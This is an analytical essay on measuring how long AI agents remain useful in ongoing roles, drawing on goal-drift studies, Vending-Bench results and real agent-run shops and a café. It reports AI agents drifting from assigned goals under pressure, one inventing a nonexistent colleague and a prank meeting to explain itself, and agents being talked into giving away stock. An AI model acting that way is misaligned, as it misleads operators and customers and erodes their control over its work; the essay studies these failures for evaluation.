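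Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift by putting agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. An agent might have the goal of minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in, while receiving emails and news articles that push it towards profit. The drift score is the share of the budget that the agent invests in line with its goal in a parallel run without this pressure, minus the share it invests that way under pressure. If the share is 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2. They also scored inaction, such as failing to sell the wrong stocks after a temporary goal had ended.

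All four models tested drifted to some degree. When the instructions only stated a goal of maximising profit, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Instructions to ignore everything else reduced drift significantly, and the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens. Small scores can arise by chance, because the score counts movement away from the goal but sets movement towards it to zero. If luck alone made the difference between two runs vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an agent that never drifted would still average 0.04.

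Newer models drift much less under the same pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found practically no drift over 30 simulated quarters in any model tested except GPT-4o-mini, the only one also tested in the earlier study.

### The fall in tool use after day 120

Backlund and Petersson found that average daily tool use in their simulated vending business fell noticeably after about 120 days. They attribute most of the drop in their two best models to runs that had already ended, though the decline resembles behavioural drift.

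The rule that ends each run after 2,000 messages can produce such a fall even if no agent changes. Suppose one agent uses 20 messages a day and another uses 10. The first reaches the limit on day 100 and the second on day 200. On day 50 the average is 15 messages per agent. On day 150 it is 5 if the finished run counts as zero, and 10 if only the remaining run counts. Leaving out finished runs removes only part of the false decline, because the busiest agents reach the limit first.

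Comparing each run with its own baseline avoids this problem and shows that some of the decline was real. OpenAI's o3-mini hardly used its tools for long stretches, and its net worth fell at around day 150. In its most profitable run, it spent some periods only waiting for the next day, without restocking or emailing suppliers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to the same daily routine throughout its best run.

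### Does drift keep growing?

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) presents a much bleaker picture. It proposes an Agent Stability Index for teams of agents, which combines twelve measures in four categories: consistent responses (30% of the score), patterns of tool use (25%), coordination between agents (25%), and behavioural boundaries such as answer length, new kinds of error and human interventions (20%). A score of 1 means perfect stability. The first 20 interactions serve as the baseline, and an index below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions triggers an alarm.

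Rath reports that drifting systems succeed at 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones, a relative fall of 42%. They also need 0.98 human interventions per task instead of 0.31, a 3.2-fold rise. These figures are projections from a simulation of 847 workflows, not observations of real agents, so they don't measure how common or severe drift is in practice. The rise in interventions is also partly circular, because the intervention rate is one of the measures used to classify a system as drifting. And since the baseline starts at the first interaction, an agent that is still learning its job could be classified as drifting.

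*ADE-PRF* (2026) uses live data from six agent profiles over 15 days and combines 20 signals into a health score out of 100. Its developers report that 99.65% of their eight-hour forecasts came within 10 points of the actual score. But the score ranged only from about 54 to 93, and the forecasts predict the score itself, so their accuracy is weak evidence of whether the agents' work was getting worse.

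In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) found that drift fluctuated around a fairly constant level and did not keep growing. They measured drift as how far a model's probabilities for the next token diverged from those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, given the same conversation. In one task, a model had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while a user pressed it to be more conversational and add personal anecdotes. In another, models played customers of a shop or an airline.

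To estimate the level at which divergence settles, Dongre and colleagues fitted the line ΔD = a + b·D, where D is the current divergence and ΔD is its change by the next turn. If b is negative, divergence tends to fall when it is above −a/b and rise when it is below, so −a/b is the estimated level. For the smaller Llama model in the rewriting task, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, which gives a level of 20.4. Reminding that model of its instructions lowered the level to 17.6. With reminders, the larger Llama's level rose slightly, from 14.8 to 15.7, although reminders reduced the average divergence of all three models in the customer task.

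This evidence covers only eight to ten turns, very few for an ongoing role. Independent noise around a fixed level would also give a b of about −1, so the fitted line doesn't show that anything is pulling the model back. A slow trend could easily go undetected over so few turns. If divergence rose by half a point per turn, it would rise only 4 points in eight turns, about the size of the larger Llama's ordinary fluctuations, but 50 points in 100 turns.

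Drift can level off and still leave an agent useless. In the customer task, a language model acting as judge gave the models without reminders only 2.7 to 2.9 out of 5. Accuracy in Şenol's conversations also levelled off, at about 10%. Rath leaves open whether drifting systems eventually settle, and no study described here follows real agents for long enough to find out.

Variation between identical runs makes small changes harder to interpret. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent models each request 20 or 30 times with temperature, which controls how much chance affects word choice, set to zero. The number of distinct answers was 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o-mini and 9% for a small Llama model. At a temperature of 0.7, nearly every answer was different. The study compared wording, not meaning, so many of these differences may be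 harmless.

This variation has no direction in time and would be present on the agent's first day, so it belongs in the baseline's spread, although Nicholson calls it drift. If an operator runs an agent once in March and once in June and gets different answers, that is not enough to show drift, because the difference could come from this variation.

### An agent that improves

Suppose the shop agent finds better products in its third month and its sales rise from 40 to 48 a day. A chart that detects changes in both directions would flag this after about ten days, and under a strict reading of the definition, the drift horizon would end there. An owner deciding whether to keep the agent should count only changes for the worse, as Arike and colleagues do.

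The shop owner should raise the baseline after a lasting improvement. Suppose daily sales rise from 40 to 48, then fall back to 40 in month eight. The drop would look normal on a chart that still uses the original baseline of 40, but with the baseline updated to 48, the owner would see the loss in about ten days. She shouldn't lower the baseline every time sales slip, though. If she recalculated it every month, an agent whose daily sales fell by one each month could go from 40 to 16 in two years with few or no alarms.

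She also needs a fixed minimum, such as the net value the best replacement would produce. An agent that has fallen from 48 to 40 has drifted but may still be better than anything she could replace it with.

### A market that changes

Suppose roadworks begin outside the shop and daily sales fall from 40 to 32. The chart raises an alarm after about ten days, just as it would if the agent had stopped restocking. To tell which cause is responsible, the owner again needs a comparison shop without the agent. If a similar shop next door, run by a person, also loses eight sales a day, the difference between the shops hasn't changed and the agent hasn't drifted.

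Using a comparison shop makes detection slower, because its sales vary too. If sales at both shops have a standard deviation of 8 and vary independently, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 11.3. To keep false alarms as rare as before, the owner would have to raise the threshold from 40 to about 74, and a loss of eight sales a day would then take about 18 days to detect. Averaging ten comparison shops removes most of the added delay.

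Now suppose the person next door responds to the roadworks by starting deliveries and recovers most of the lost sales, while the agent carries on as before. The agent's behaviour hasn't drifted, but its results have fallen behind a competent manager's. Adapting to changes like this is part of an ongoing role, so the owner should count the gap in results as a departure, even though a chart of the agent's behaviour alone wouldn't show it.

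### A model that is replaced in mid-role

Operators sometimes replace the model while the agent keeps its name, notes and duties. The old model's record is then censored on the day of the change, unless the operator replaced it because it was getting worse. The new model needs its own start-up period and its own baseline. An operator who wants to measure how long the role as a whole is performed competently also needs to keep the old baseline, to see whether the replacement made performance better or worse.

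Relying on the new baseline alone is risky because a model can inherit its predecessor's drift. Menon and colleagues had newer models take over the simulated fund from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted for 30 quarters. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had shown almost no drift when they started from scratch, generally continued in the wrong direction. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Results varied a lot between runs, so one successful handover is weak evidence that the next will succeed.

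In a longer version of the experiment, where the goal had changed along the way, most models recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but failed to sell the stocks they had inherited. Similarly, a new shop agent could place sensible orders but leave its predecessor's unsellable umbrellas on the shelf. If the owner measured a new baseline in those weeks, it would include the cost of the umbrellas, so she would never see that cost as drift.

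### A steady agent can be steadily bad

An agent that sold nothing during its reference period has a baseline of zero. Its sales can't fall below that, so its drift horizon is unlimited. A developer could get much the same effect by deliberately keeping the baseline low. Measures of how a system's parts communicate have the same limitation. Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026), in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, propose measuring how strongly each message shapes the next. They note that a system can stay coherent by this measure while doing the wrong task, and that a system whose structure has changed may still give acceptable answers.

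Drift can show that something changed, roughly when, and in which direction. This helps an owner find the cause, because if she can date the change to day 61, she can look up what happened that day. But unless someone has also judged the baseline, she can't know from drift whether the agent was worth having before the change.

If she has already made that judgement, she can use a drift chart to decide how long to keep relying on it. Suppose she spent a week in March checking the agent's orders, prices and accounts, and concluded that the agent was worth keeping. As long as sales, complaints and stock levels stay near their March values and the alternatives haven't improved, she has some reason to think the conclusion still holds, and she can wait for an alarm from the chart before repeating the whole check.

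## The four definitions applied to the same simulated business

Backlund and Petersson's original Vending-Bench reports both how much each model earned and how long it kept selling in the same runs, so readers can compare value and duration directly. The scores are now out of date, since the models are from 2024 and 2025 and Andon Labs lists the benchmark as deprecated. The benchmark's successor reports only the final bank balance.

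### Earning and lasting

These results are from the 2025 paper. The last column shows the share of the run's simulated days that had passed when sales stopped.

| Model | Mean net worth | Worst run | Days until sales stop | Share of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 82.2% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 80.3% |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 67 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 43.8% |
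| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 71 | 73.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 15 | 42.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 12.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 50 | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 25 | 15.8% |

"Days until sales stop" roughly approximates the time to the first unrecoverable error when the agent has to recover alone. It tends to overestimate that time, because a machine can keep selling its remaining stock for some days after the agent stops refilling it.

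Spearman's rank correlation measures how far two rankings agree, from 1 (the same order) to −1 (the reverse order). If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, then

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n · (n² − 1))

For the nine models, in order of net worth, the differences between the value rank and the duration rank are 0, 0, 3, 1, 3, 3, 2, 4 and 2. Their squares add up to 52, so ρ = 1 − 312/720, or about 0.57.

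Nearly all of that agreement comes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, which came first and second on both measures. Among the other seven models, the correlation is only 0.07. GPT-4o kept selling for 65 days but lost a third of its $500. Gemini 1.5 Flash kept selling for only 15 days on average but finished with more than it started with, because one of its five runs did very well while the other four failed within days. GPT-4o mini sold more items than the human did, but too cheaply to make much money.

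By May 2026, Andon Labs' leaderboard for the same benchmark showed nine newer models, and the lead had split:

| Measure | Leading model in the 2025 paper | Leading model on the later board |
|---|---|---|
| Mean net worth | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, $2,218 | Grok 4, $4,694 |
| Worst run | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, $476 | Gemini 3 Pro, $3,770 |
| Days until sales stop | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 102 | GPT-5, 363 |

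An owner could reasonably have picked any of the three later leaders. Grok 4 had the highest mean, but Gemini 3 Pro had a better worst run. Gemini 3 Pro's mean can't be lower than its worst run, so choosing it over Grok 4 would have cost the owner at most $924 a run on average.

The rank correlation between mean net worth and days was about 0.82 on the later board, even though different models led. It was 0.57 on the earlier board, but nine models are too few to establish that it rose. Rough 95% intervals are −0.2 to 0.9 for the earlier figure and 0.3 to 0.96 for the later one. The ranks are also uncertain because each is based on a handful of runs. Gemini 2.0 Pro's mean and minimum are identical, both in dollars and in items sold, which suggests that its row may be based on a single run.

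### Runs that end before the agent fails

The human's 67 days are censored because the person stopped after five hours while still selling, which is why the last column shows 100%. The correct entry is "at least 67 days", so the human's fourth place by days, behind GPT-4o mini's 71, can't be treated as a real ranking between the two.

Some of the models' figures are probably too low for the same reason. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to its routine throughout its best run, so the 102-day average probably includes at least one run that ended while the agent was still making sales. Treating the end of such a run as a failure understates how long the best agents last.

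The net value rate gives a different order again, with the human ahead of o3-mini. The human gained $344 in 67 days, or $5.14 a day. o3-mini finished with a higher net worth, having gained $407, but its runs averaged at least 86 days, so it made at most $4.73 a day. Neither rate subtracts anything for the work itself, which took the human five hours.

The 2,000-message cap also penalises agents that do more each day, because they reach it sooner. To reach day 363 within the cap, an agent can average only about 5.5 messages a day. If extra work brings in extra money, the behaviour that raises an agent's earnings also shortens its duration under the cap.

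Dividing by the length of the run doesn't solve the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was second on the later board by days (350) and last of the nine by share of run (77.8%). An agent that sold for 350 days in each of five 450-day runs would get exactly those figures. It would get almost the same figures, 350 days and 80%, if it sold until the end of four runs of about 437 days and never sold anything in the fifth. An owner would want to know whether the agent stops selling late in every run or usually sells throughout but occasionally never starts.

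How an agent fails also affects its share of the run. Simulated time passes only when the agent uses a tool. If an agent stops selling on day 60 and then does nothing but wait for the next morning, hundreds of empty days may follow, and its share may fall below 20%. If it stops using tools altogether, simulated time stops too, so its share is close to 100%.

Duration also depends on the shop's finances. When Backlund and Petersson raised the daily fee from $2 to $5 for GPT-4o mini, every run ended before day 100, which is about when an idle agent would have spent its $500. Removing the fee didn't increase sales, because the agent tended to get stuck waiting for the next day.

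### Other simulated businesses

Value and duration also agree only partly in newer tests. *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put seven models in charge of a simulated supermarket for up to 180 days. The rank correlation between days survived and final net worth was about 0.59. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lasted the full 180 days but lost money, finishing with about 24,000 and 10,000 after starting with 30,000. Four other models survived between 58 and 73 days, while a store that sold nothing and paid the daily rent of 600 would have run out of cash in 50. The paper shows results from only one run per model, chosen for its length, so they are weak evidence of how a typical run goes.

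A business can also stop operating and still score well. In *CEO-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.8 was one of three models whose best run finished above the starting balance of $1 million, although its customer base fell to zero partway through the simulation. It had built up cash early and then become more passive. This is a success if measured by final cash, but a count of days until sales stop would have ended months before the simulation did.

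Averages can also hide bad runs. In the simulated export business in *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026), the strongest models more than doubled their capital on average, but only four of the 15 models kept their starting capital in every trial.

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) scored 18 models on seven measures over a simulated year of running online shops. No model led on all seven, but with that many models and measures, a single leader would be surprising even if the measures were closely related. GPT-5.6 Sol turned ¥100,000 into about ¥1.43 million but ranked 16th at avoiding fraudulent suppliers. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at avoiding them and made a middling profit. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found a similar split on finished tasks, where some models' capability and reliability rankings differed by several positions.

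### Three agents over 52 weeks: an invented example

Vending-Bench has no column for needed interventions, although Anthropic says the benchmark arose from a need to test whether models can work for days or weeks without human intervention. It also doesn't fit a baseline, and for some models it couldn't. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, stopped selling after eight days on average, before a useful reference period would have ended.

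The following example supplies both. All its numbers are invented. Three agents, called Steady, Risky and Needy here, run similar shops for a year.

| | Steady | Risky | Needy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly earnings before supervision and damage | $150 | $400 in weeks 1–39 | $420 in weeks 1–30, then $370 |
| Needed interventions | 4 | 2 | 104 |
| Owner's time | 4 hours | 1 hour | 78 hours |
| Damage | none | $5,000 lost in week 40 | none |

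In week 40 Risky ignores a recall notice and keeps selling contaminated food. The shop loses $5,000 that week and then loses its licence, so it earns nothing for the rest of the year. An informed person would have stepped in when the notice arrived, so this counts as a needed intervention even though nobody intervened. The log shows only one intervention, in week 15.

The owner values her time at $30 an hour. She counts an error as unrecoverable if she can't restore the shop within four weeks for $2,000. To measure drift, she discards weeks 1–4, uses weeks 5–12 as the reference period, and decides beforehand to count a lasting fall of more than $40 in weekly earnings as drift. For simplicity, we assume she dates any fall correctly.

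| Measure | Steady | Risky | Needy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time between needed interventions | 13 weeks | **20 weeks** | 3.5 days |
| Time to first unrecoverable error | **at least 52 weeks** | 40 weeks | **at least 52 weeks** |
| Net value per week | $148 | $203 | **$354** |
| Drift horizon | **at least 40 weeks** | 27 weeks | 18 weeks |

Risky runs for 40 weeks with two interventions, so its mean interval is 20 weeks. Its net value is 39 weeks at $400, minus $5,000 and $30 for one hour of the owner's time, which comes to $10,570, or $203 for each of the year's 52 weeks. Needy earns $20,740 and uses $2,340 of the owner's time, which leaves $18,400. Needy's drift horizon runs from week 13 to week 30.

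No agent leads on every measure. Risky needs help least often, Needy makes the most money, and Steady stays at its baseline the longest. Steady and Needy tie on unrecoverable errors only because the year ended before either made one.

The ranking depends heavily on a single week, because any comparison that ends before the rare disaster will favour the agent that is going to have it. If the owner had stopped watching at the end of week 39, Risky would have led on interventions and on net value, at $399 a week, and tied for first on the other two definitions.

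Turning net value into a horizon separates the agents more sharply. Suppose the best replacement would net $180 a week, and the owner compares that with each agent's four-week average. Needy stays above that level for at least 49 weeks and Risky for 36. Steady never reaches $180, so its horizon is zero, although it leads or ties on two of the four measures in the table.

### Which definitions imply which

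If the same minimum standard applies throughout, the first needed intervention comes no later than the first unrecoverable error. Somebody should have stopped Risky from selling the recalled food in week 40, so the first needed intervention had to come by then, and it came in week 15. This rule doesn't hold if no human could have prevented the error, or if the damage takes longer to appear than the period over which the owner judges interventions. If she looks only two weeks ahead, she may see no need to step in over a contract that will bankrupt the shop in six months.

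The reverse doesn't hold, since Needy required 104 interventions but made no unrecoverable errors, though only because the owner was there to help. If an agent has to recover alone, the two definitions become nearly the same, because somebody else has to repair any error it can't. Needy's first unrecoverable error might then come within days. The main remaining difference is that an agent may also need a human to prevent a temporary dip or to make a decision that only the owner can make.

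An unrecoverable error also implies drift if the baseline was above the minimum by more than the drift threshold and the owner tracks the same quantity that the minimum is set on. This is because performance that can't return to the minimum can't return to the baseline either. But the error and the drift may begin at different times. A slow decline can start long before recovery becomes impossible, and a leak of customers' card numbers may not affect sales until newspapers report it.

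Drift and needed interventions are independent. Needy's earnings fell by $50 a week in week 31, which is drift, but the shop was still far above any sensible minimum and the fall required no intervention. Needy also needed two interventions a week from the start, but these don't count as drift because they were part of its baseline.

The net value rate is related to the other measures by arithmetic. If v is average earnings per week before supervision and damage, c the cost of an intervention, I the mean number of weeks between interventions that somebody actually makes, and L the average weekly damage, then

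g = v − c/I − L

For Needy, v is $399, each intervention costs $22.50 and I is half a week, so g is $399 − $45, or $354. All else equal, longer intervals between interventions and fewer disasters raise net value. But v also differs between agents, and here those differences are much larger than the differences in supervision costs, so the agent that needs the most help has the highest net value. An agent's net value therefore can't be determined from its interventions, errors and drift without v, and an agent with a high net value may still need interventions, make errors or drift.

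If the owner knows an agent's baseline, she can use drift to learn something about its net value horizon. Suppose she tracks net value, the baseline is $300 a week, the drift threshold is $40 and the best replacement would net $180. As long as the agent hasn't drifted, its average is above $260, well above the replacement's $180, so apart from bad luck its net value horizon hasn't ended. She needs to know the baseline because an agent can start with one below $180 and never drift, as Steady did.

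## Which definitions predict usefulness

An agent's usefulness is what the operator gains by keeping it in the role instead of using the best alternative. Net value per period comes closest to measuring this, but the operator can calculate it only after a period ends, so she has to forecast it when deciding whether to keep the agent. Interventions, unrecoverable errors and drift are worth measuring if they make that forecast more accurate.

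### An account per day

Listing the running cost separately in the earlier formula for net value gives four terms, here counted per day:

u = v − r − c/I − D/M

Here v is gross value (a shop's sales, less stock and rent) and r is the cost of running the agent. An intervention costs c, and somebody makes one every I days on average. An unrecoverable error costs D, including the cost of starting again, and happens every M days on average. For an agent that gets help six times a day, the account might look like this:

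| Item | Per day |
|---|---|
| Gross value | $400 |
| Running cost | −$60 |
| Supervision: six interventions at $20 | −$120 |
| Expected loss: a $20,000 error every 200 days | −$100 |
| Net value | $120 |

If the best alternative is to close the shop at no cost, the agent's usefulness is $120 a day. If a human manager would net $150 after wages, keeping the agent costs the owner $30 a day.

Longer intervals raise the net value, but by less each time:

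| Change | Net value per day |
|---|---|
| None | $120 |
| Interventions every 8 hours instead of every 4 | $180 |
| Unrecoverable errors every 400 days instead of every 200 | $170 |
| Both | $230 |
| No interventions or unrecoverable errors at all | $340 |

Doubling the interval between interventions halves their daily cost, so a second doubling saves half as much as the first. Once the agent needs help only once a week, another doubling saves the owner $1.43 a day. A 15% rise in gross value is worth $60 a day, as much as the first doubling.

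Supervision costs more than unrecoverable errors if the agent needs more than D/c interventions per unrecoverable error. In this shop D/c is 1,000 and the agent needs 1,200, so supervision is slightly the larger cost. If an unrecoverable error cost $100,000, the expected loss would be $500 a day, and the agent would lose money even if it needed no interventions.

The owner's accounts will often not show the expected loss. If the hazard is constant, about 87% of four-week periods contain no unrecoverable error, and in those periods the agent appears to net $220 a day. Even 200 days without an error would not rule out, at 95% confidence, an expected loss of $300 a day, which would make the net value −$80 a day.

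The formula fails if the owner treats I and M as independent when interventions prevent errors. If she cuts her interventions from six a day to three, she saves $60 a day, but M also falls if some of the skipped interventions would have prevented an unrecoverable error. If M falls to 125 days, the expected daily loss rises by $60, which cancels the saving. If it falls to 100 days, she is $40 a day worse off. Doubling the interval between interventions is worth the full $60 only if the agent needs less help.

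The owner can use drift to check whether the figures in the account still hold, though drift has no term of its own. If gross value starts to fall by $2 a day, the $120 falls to zero after 60 days, although the average over that period is still about $60. A chart of sales would show that decline but not a rise in the number of interventions, so she needs to track each term.

### Project Vend

Several real businesses run by agents have now lasted long enough to test which definitions predict usefulness. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it for about a month. Andon Labs restocked the shop and also posed as its wholesaler without telling the agent.

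The shop lost money. The agent sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist, and gave some items away. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the agent but expected better instructions and tools to fix many of the failures.

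Some corrections didn't last. An employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. The agent announced that it would end discount codes, then brought them back within days. That intervention would count only once in the account above, but the owner of such a shop would have to keep repeating it.

The agent recovered from its strangest failure on its own. On 31 March it described a conversation with a colleague who didn't exist, and the next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. It then noticed that it was April Fools' Day, made up a meeting in which someone had explained the episode as a prank, and went back to work. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the failure or how the agent recovered. An observer on the first evening could easily have recorded the error as unrecoverable.

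Andon Labs later ran more machines with other models. According to its *Safety Report* (2025), by August 2025 it had seven in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, with total sales of more than $14,000. None had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened. One agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. It also accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck at $1. When a customer asked whether this was viable, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and then cancelled the orders. Customers in an office who were partly trying to fool the agent had little reason to object, but a stranger holding $50,000 of credit might have sued, and the error could then have been unrecoverable.

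Another machine went bankrupt after *Wall Street Journal* reporters who were testing it talked the agent into giving away all its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The loss was only hundreds of dollars. An agent with no other money could not recover from that, but an operator could restart the machine by buying more snacks.

### Andon Market

By 2026 Andon Labs considered vending machines "too easy" for the best models, according to its launch post for Andon Market, quoted in Claw Times. Andon Market, the company's next project, is a gift shop that opened in San Francisco on 10 April. An agent called Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chooses the stock, sets the prices and manages the staff. Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000 and told it to make a profit.

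The rent is $7,500 a month, and the first two clerks earned $22 to $24 an hour, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), citing the *New York Times*. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs employs the clerks itself and guarantees their pay.

Luna calculated early on that the shop needed to take in about $500 a day to break even. By then the shop had lost about $13,000, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which relays Bloomberg. Luna also predicted a profit within three months, which the founders called unlikely in KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.

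After five months the shop had taken in about $20,000, according to etailment (2026), a German retail news site. That is about $130 a day, roughly a quarter of Luna's break-even figure. The model had also cost about $20,000, and just over $60,000 of the original money was left. SFGate's reporter, quoted by Slashdot, also saw a balance of $60,000 in September but wrote that revenue was far below the cost of the model.

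These figures seem to conflict with an August report. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which relays the *New York Times*, describes the shop as "down $62,000". A shop that sells $130 of goods a day can't have cut its losses from $62,000 to $40,000 within weeks. One guess is that somebody misread "down to $62,000", which would nearly match September's balance. Another is that the August figure includes the model's bill of about $20,000, if Andon Labs pays that separately.

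Whichever is right, the $40,000 probably leaves out some of the shop's costs. Five months' rent comes to $37,500, and paying one clerk $23 an hour for eight hours a day would add about $28,000. The model adds another $20,000, bringing the total to about $85,000 before stock. But if the account took in $20,000 and shrank by $40,000, only $60,000 went out. If the shop was open about eight hours a day, Andon Labs had lost more than $65,000 by September.

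People also did a good deal of Luna's job as manager. Errors in the rota closed the shop for several days in the spring. *Entrepreneur* reports that Luna granted every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop. Andon Labs stepped in several times because Luna had overlooked labour law, according to *etailment*. One clerk told the *New York Times* that she had to "boss the boss". Another told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he were running the store alongside an AI with a checklist.

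The best-documented intervention concerns a clerk who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. For months it only gave warnings and arranged extra training. In August Andon Labs told it to look up its policy and consider whether the clerk was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, said that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner, which would mean that Luna needed the intervention long before August.

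### Andon Café

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm on 18 April 2026, with an agent called Mona managing a staff of baristas. At first it drew 50 to 80 visitors a day, according to Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* (2026). By early May it had sold more than $5,700 of food and drink, or very roughly $300 to $400 a day. Less than $5,000 of its budget of just over $21,000 remained, though Daily Sabah noted that much of the money had gone on one-time setup costs.

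Mona first ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and ordered too much of some items and too little of others. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the model's limited context window, telling the Associated Press that Mona forgot past orders once they fell outside it. Mona also missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times, so the café had to pay for emergency deliveries. A barista had to come in on his day off for one that arrived at 5 a.m., according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*.

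Under Gemini the café spent about $38,000 and took in $9,000, according to the Israeli news site ynet. The shortfall is larger than the original budget, so Andon Labs must have added money or paid some of the bills itself. The boom also seems to have been short, since more than $5,700 of the $9,000 had come in by early May.

Andon Labs then moved Mona to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which began to cut the orders. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI* (2026) reports that Mona noticed the café was throwing away unsold pastries and stopped ordering fresh food, which left only a wrapped chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature. Groups came in at lunchtime, asked for something to eat and left. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days in November. On many days the model cost at least as much as the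 café took in.

Once the café stopped ordering bread, it could no longer miss the baker's deadline. This probably spared the baristas many emergencies, so the supervision term in the account fell, but gross value fell too.

### How the definitions did

None of these businesses comes with a complete log, so the readings are rough:

| | Project Vend, first month | Andon Market | Andon Café |
|---|---|---|---|
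| Needed interventions | Frequent | Frequent, some of them months late | Frequent under Gemini, probably fewer afterwards |
| Unrecoverable error, with the operator's help | None in about a month | None in five months | None in almost seven months |
| Net value | Negative | At least $250 a day lost | Negative under both models |
| Drift | Too short to set a baseline | No steady baseline period reported | Sales fell from over $300 a day to probably under $100 |

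All three agents did well if judged only by unrecoverable errors. The café has the longest record, but an operator who wanted a profit would have closed it months ago. ynet reports that Andon Labs accepts the losses because it wants to learn how agents run a business. So the length of these records depends largely on how long Andon Labs was willing to pay.

The intervention record was a better warning sign at Andon Market, where frequent repairs accompanied heavy losses. At the café it was probably misleading, because the agent seems to have needed fewer repairs as it drove customers away. Someone arguably should have stepped in over the missing food, so the needed interval may have ended in the summer, but recognizing that requires a judgement about the café's sales.

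Early net value correctly predicted the direction of later results at both shops, though in May it would have been reasonable to attribute the early figures to setup costs. Early revenue was a poor predictor. The café's first weeks looked successful, but many of the customers probably came out of curiosity. Excluding those weeks as a start-up period would have left almost no data for a baseline.

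Measuring drift would have helped the café's owner, because a chart of daily sales would have shown the fall long before November. The chart would not have identified the cause, since sales had apparently dropped before the change of model and the novelty was wearing off at the same time. At Andon Market, a drift chart might have shown no change while the shop lost money every day.

The account explains why the two intervals predicted so little about usefulness. At Andon Market, sales roughly covered the model's bill and nothing else, so v − r was negative even before counting the cost of interventions and errors. At that rate, Luna could run for ten years without help or an error and still lose money. The intervals can determine whether an agent is useful only when v − r exceeds what the alternative would net, which was not true of any of these agents.

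Three loss-making businesses show that an agent can last for months without being worth keeping. There is no profitable business to compare them with, so they can't show how closely any measure tracks usefulness.

### What the simulations predicted

Simulated scores overstated real profit. All five models listed earlier from Vending-Bench 2 made money over their simulated year, while no real business described here made a meaningful profit. Part of the reason is that the simulated machine's daily fee is $2, while Andon Market's rent is about $247 a day. Even GPT-6 Astra's simulated gain of $289 a week would cover only a sixth of that rent. A shop can sell far more than a vending machine, so the comparison shows only that a good score in the simulation is weak evidence that an agent would break even running a shop.

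Customers at Anthropic's office shop constantly asked for discounts, which customers in the original Vending-Bench can't do. Luna also has employees. According to etailment, Petersson said that more ruthless models made more money in tests, so an operator who picked a manager by those scores might get one that her staff would not want to work for.

Simulations did better at predicting how agents would fail. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model behind Luna, stopped updating its notebook in one failed run of YC-Bench, the simulated startup, and at Andon Market it lost track of its own attendance policy. GPT-5.5 kept a simulated supermarket open for all 180 days of RetailBench but finished with less money than it started with, which is close to what happened at the café. But each of these is a single run, and matches are easy to find once the outcome is known.

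We can't tell from these shops whether simulations rank agents correctly. Luna and Mona differ in model, premises, products and city. Mona did change models, but the season also changed and the novelty faded. The seven vending machines came closer to a fair test because they were split among six models, but Andon Labs reported only total sales, not results for each model.

### Testing a duration measure against later value

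None of the studies discussed so far tests whether how long agents last in one period predicts their value to an operator in a later one. The nearest evidence from real use is Anthropic's finding that interventions fell as its staff's success rate rose, but both changed in the same months, so neither predicted the other. In the simulations, the correlations of about 0.6 between survival and final net worth come from the same runs, and they are partly automatic because an agent that stops selling also stops earning.

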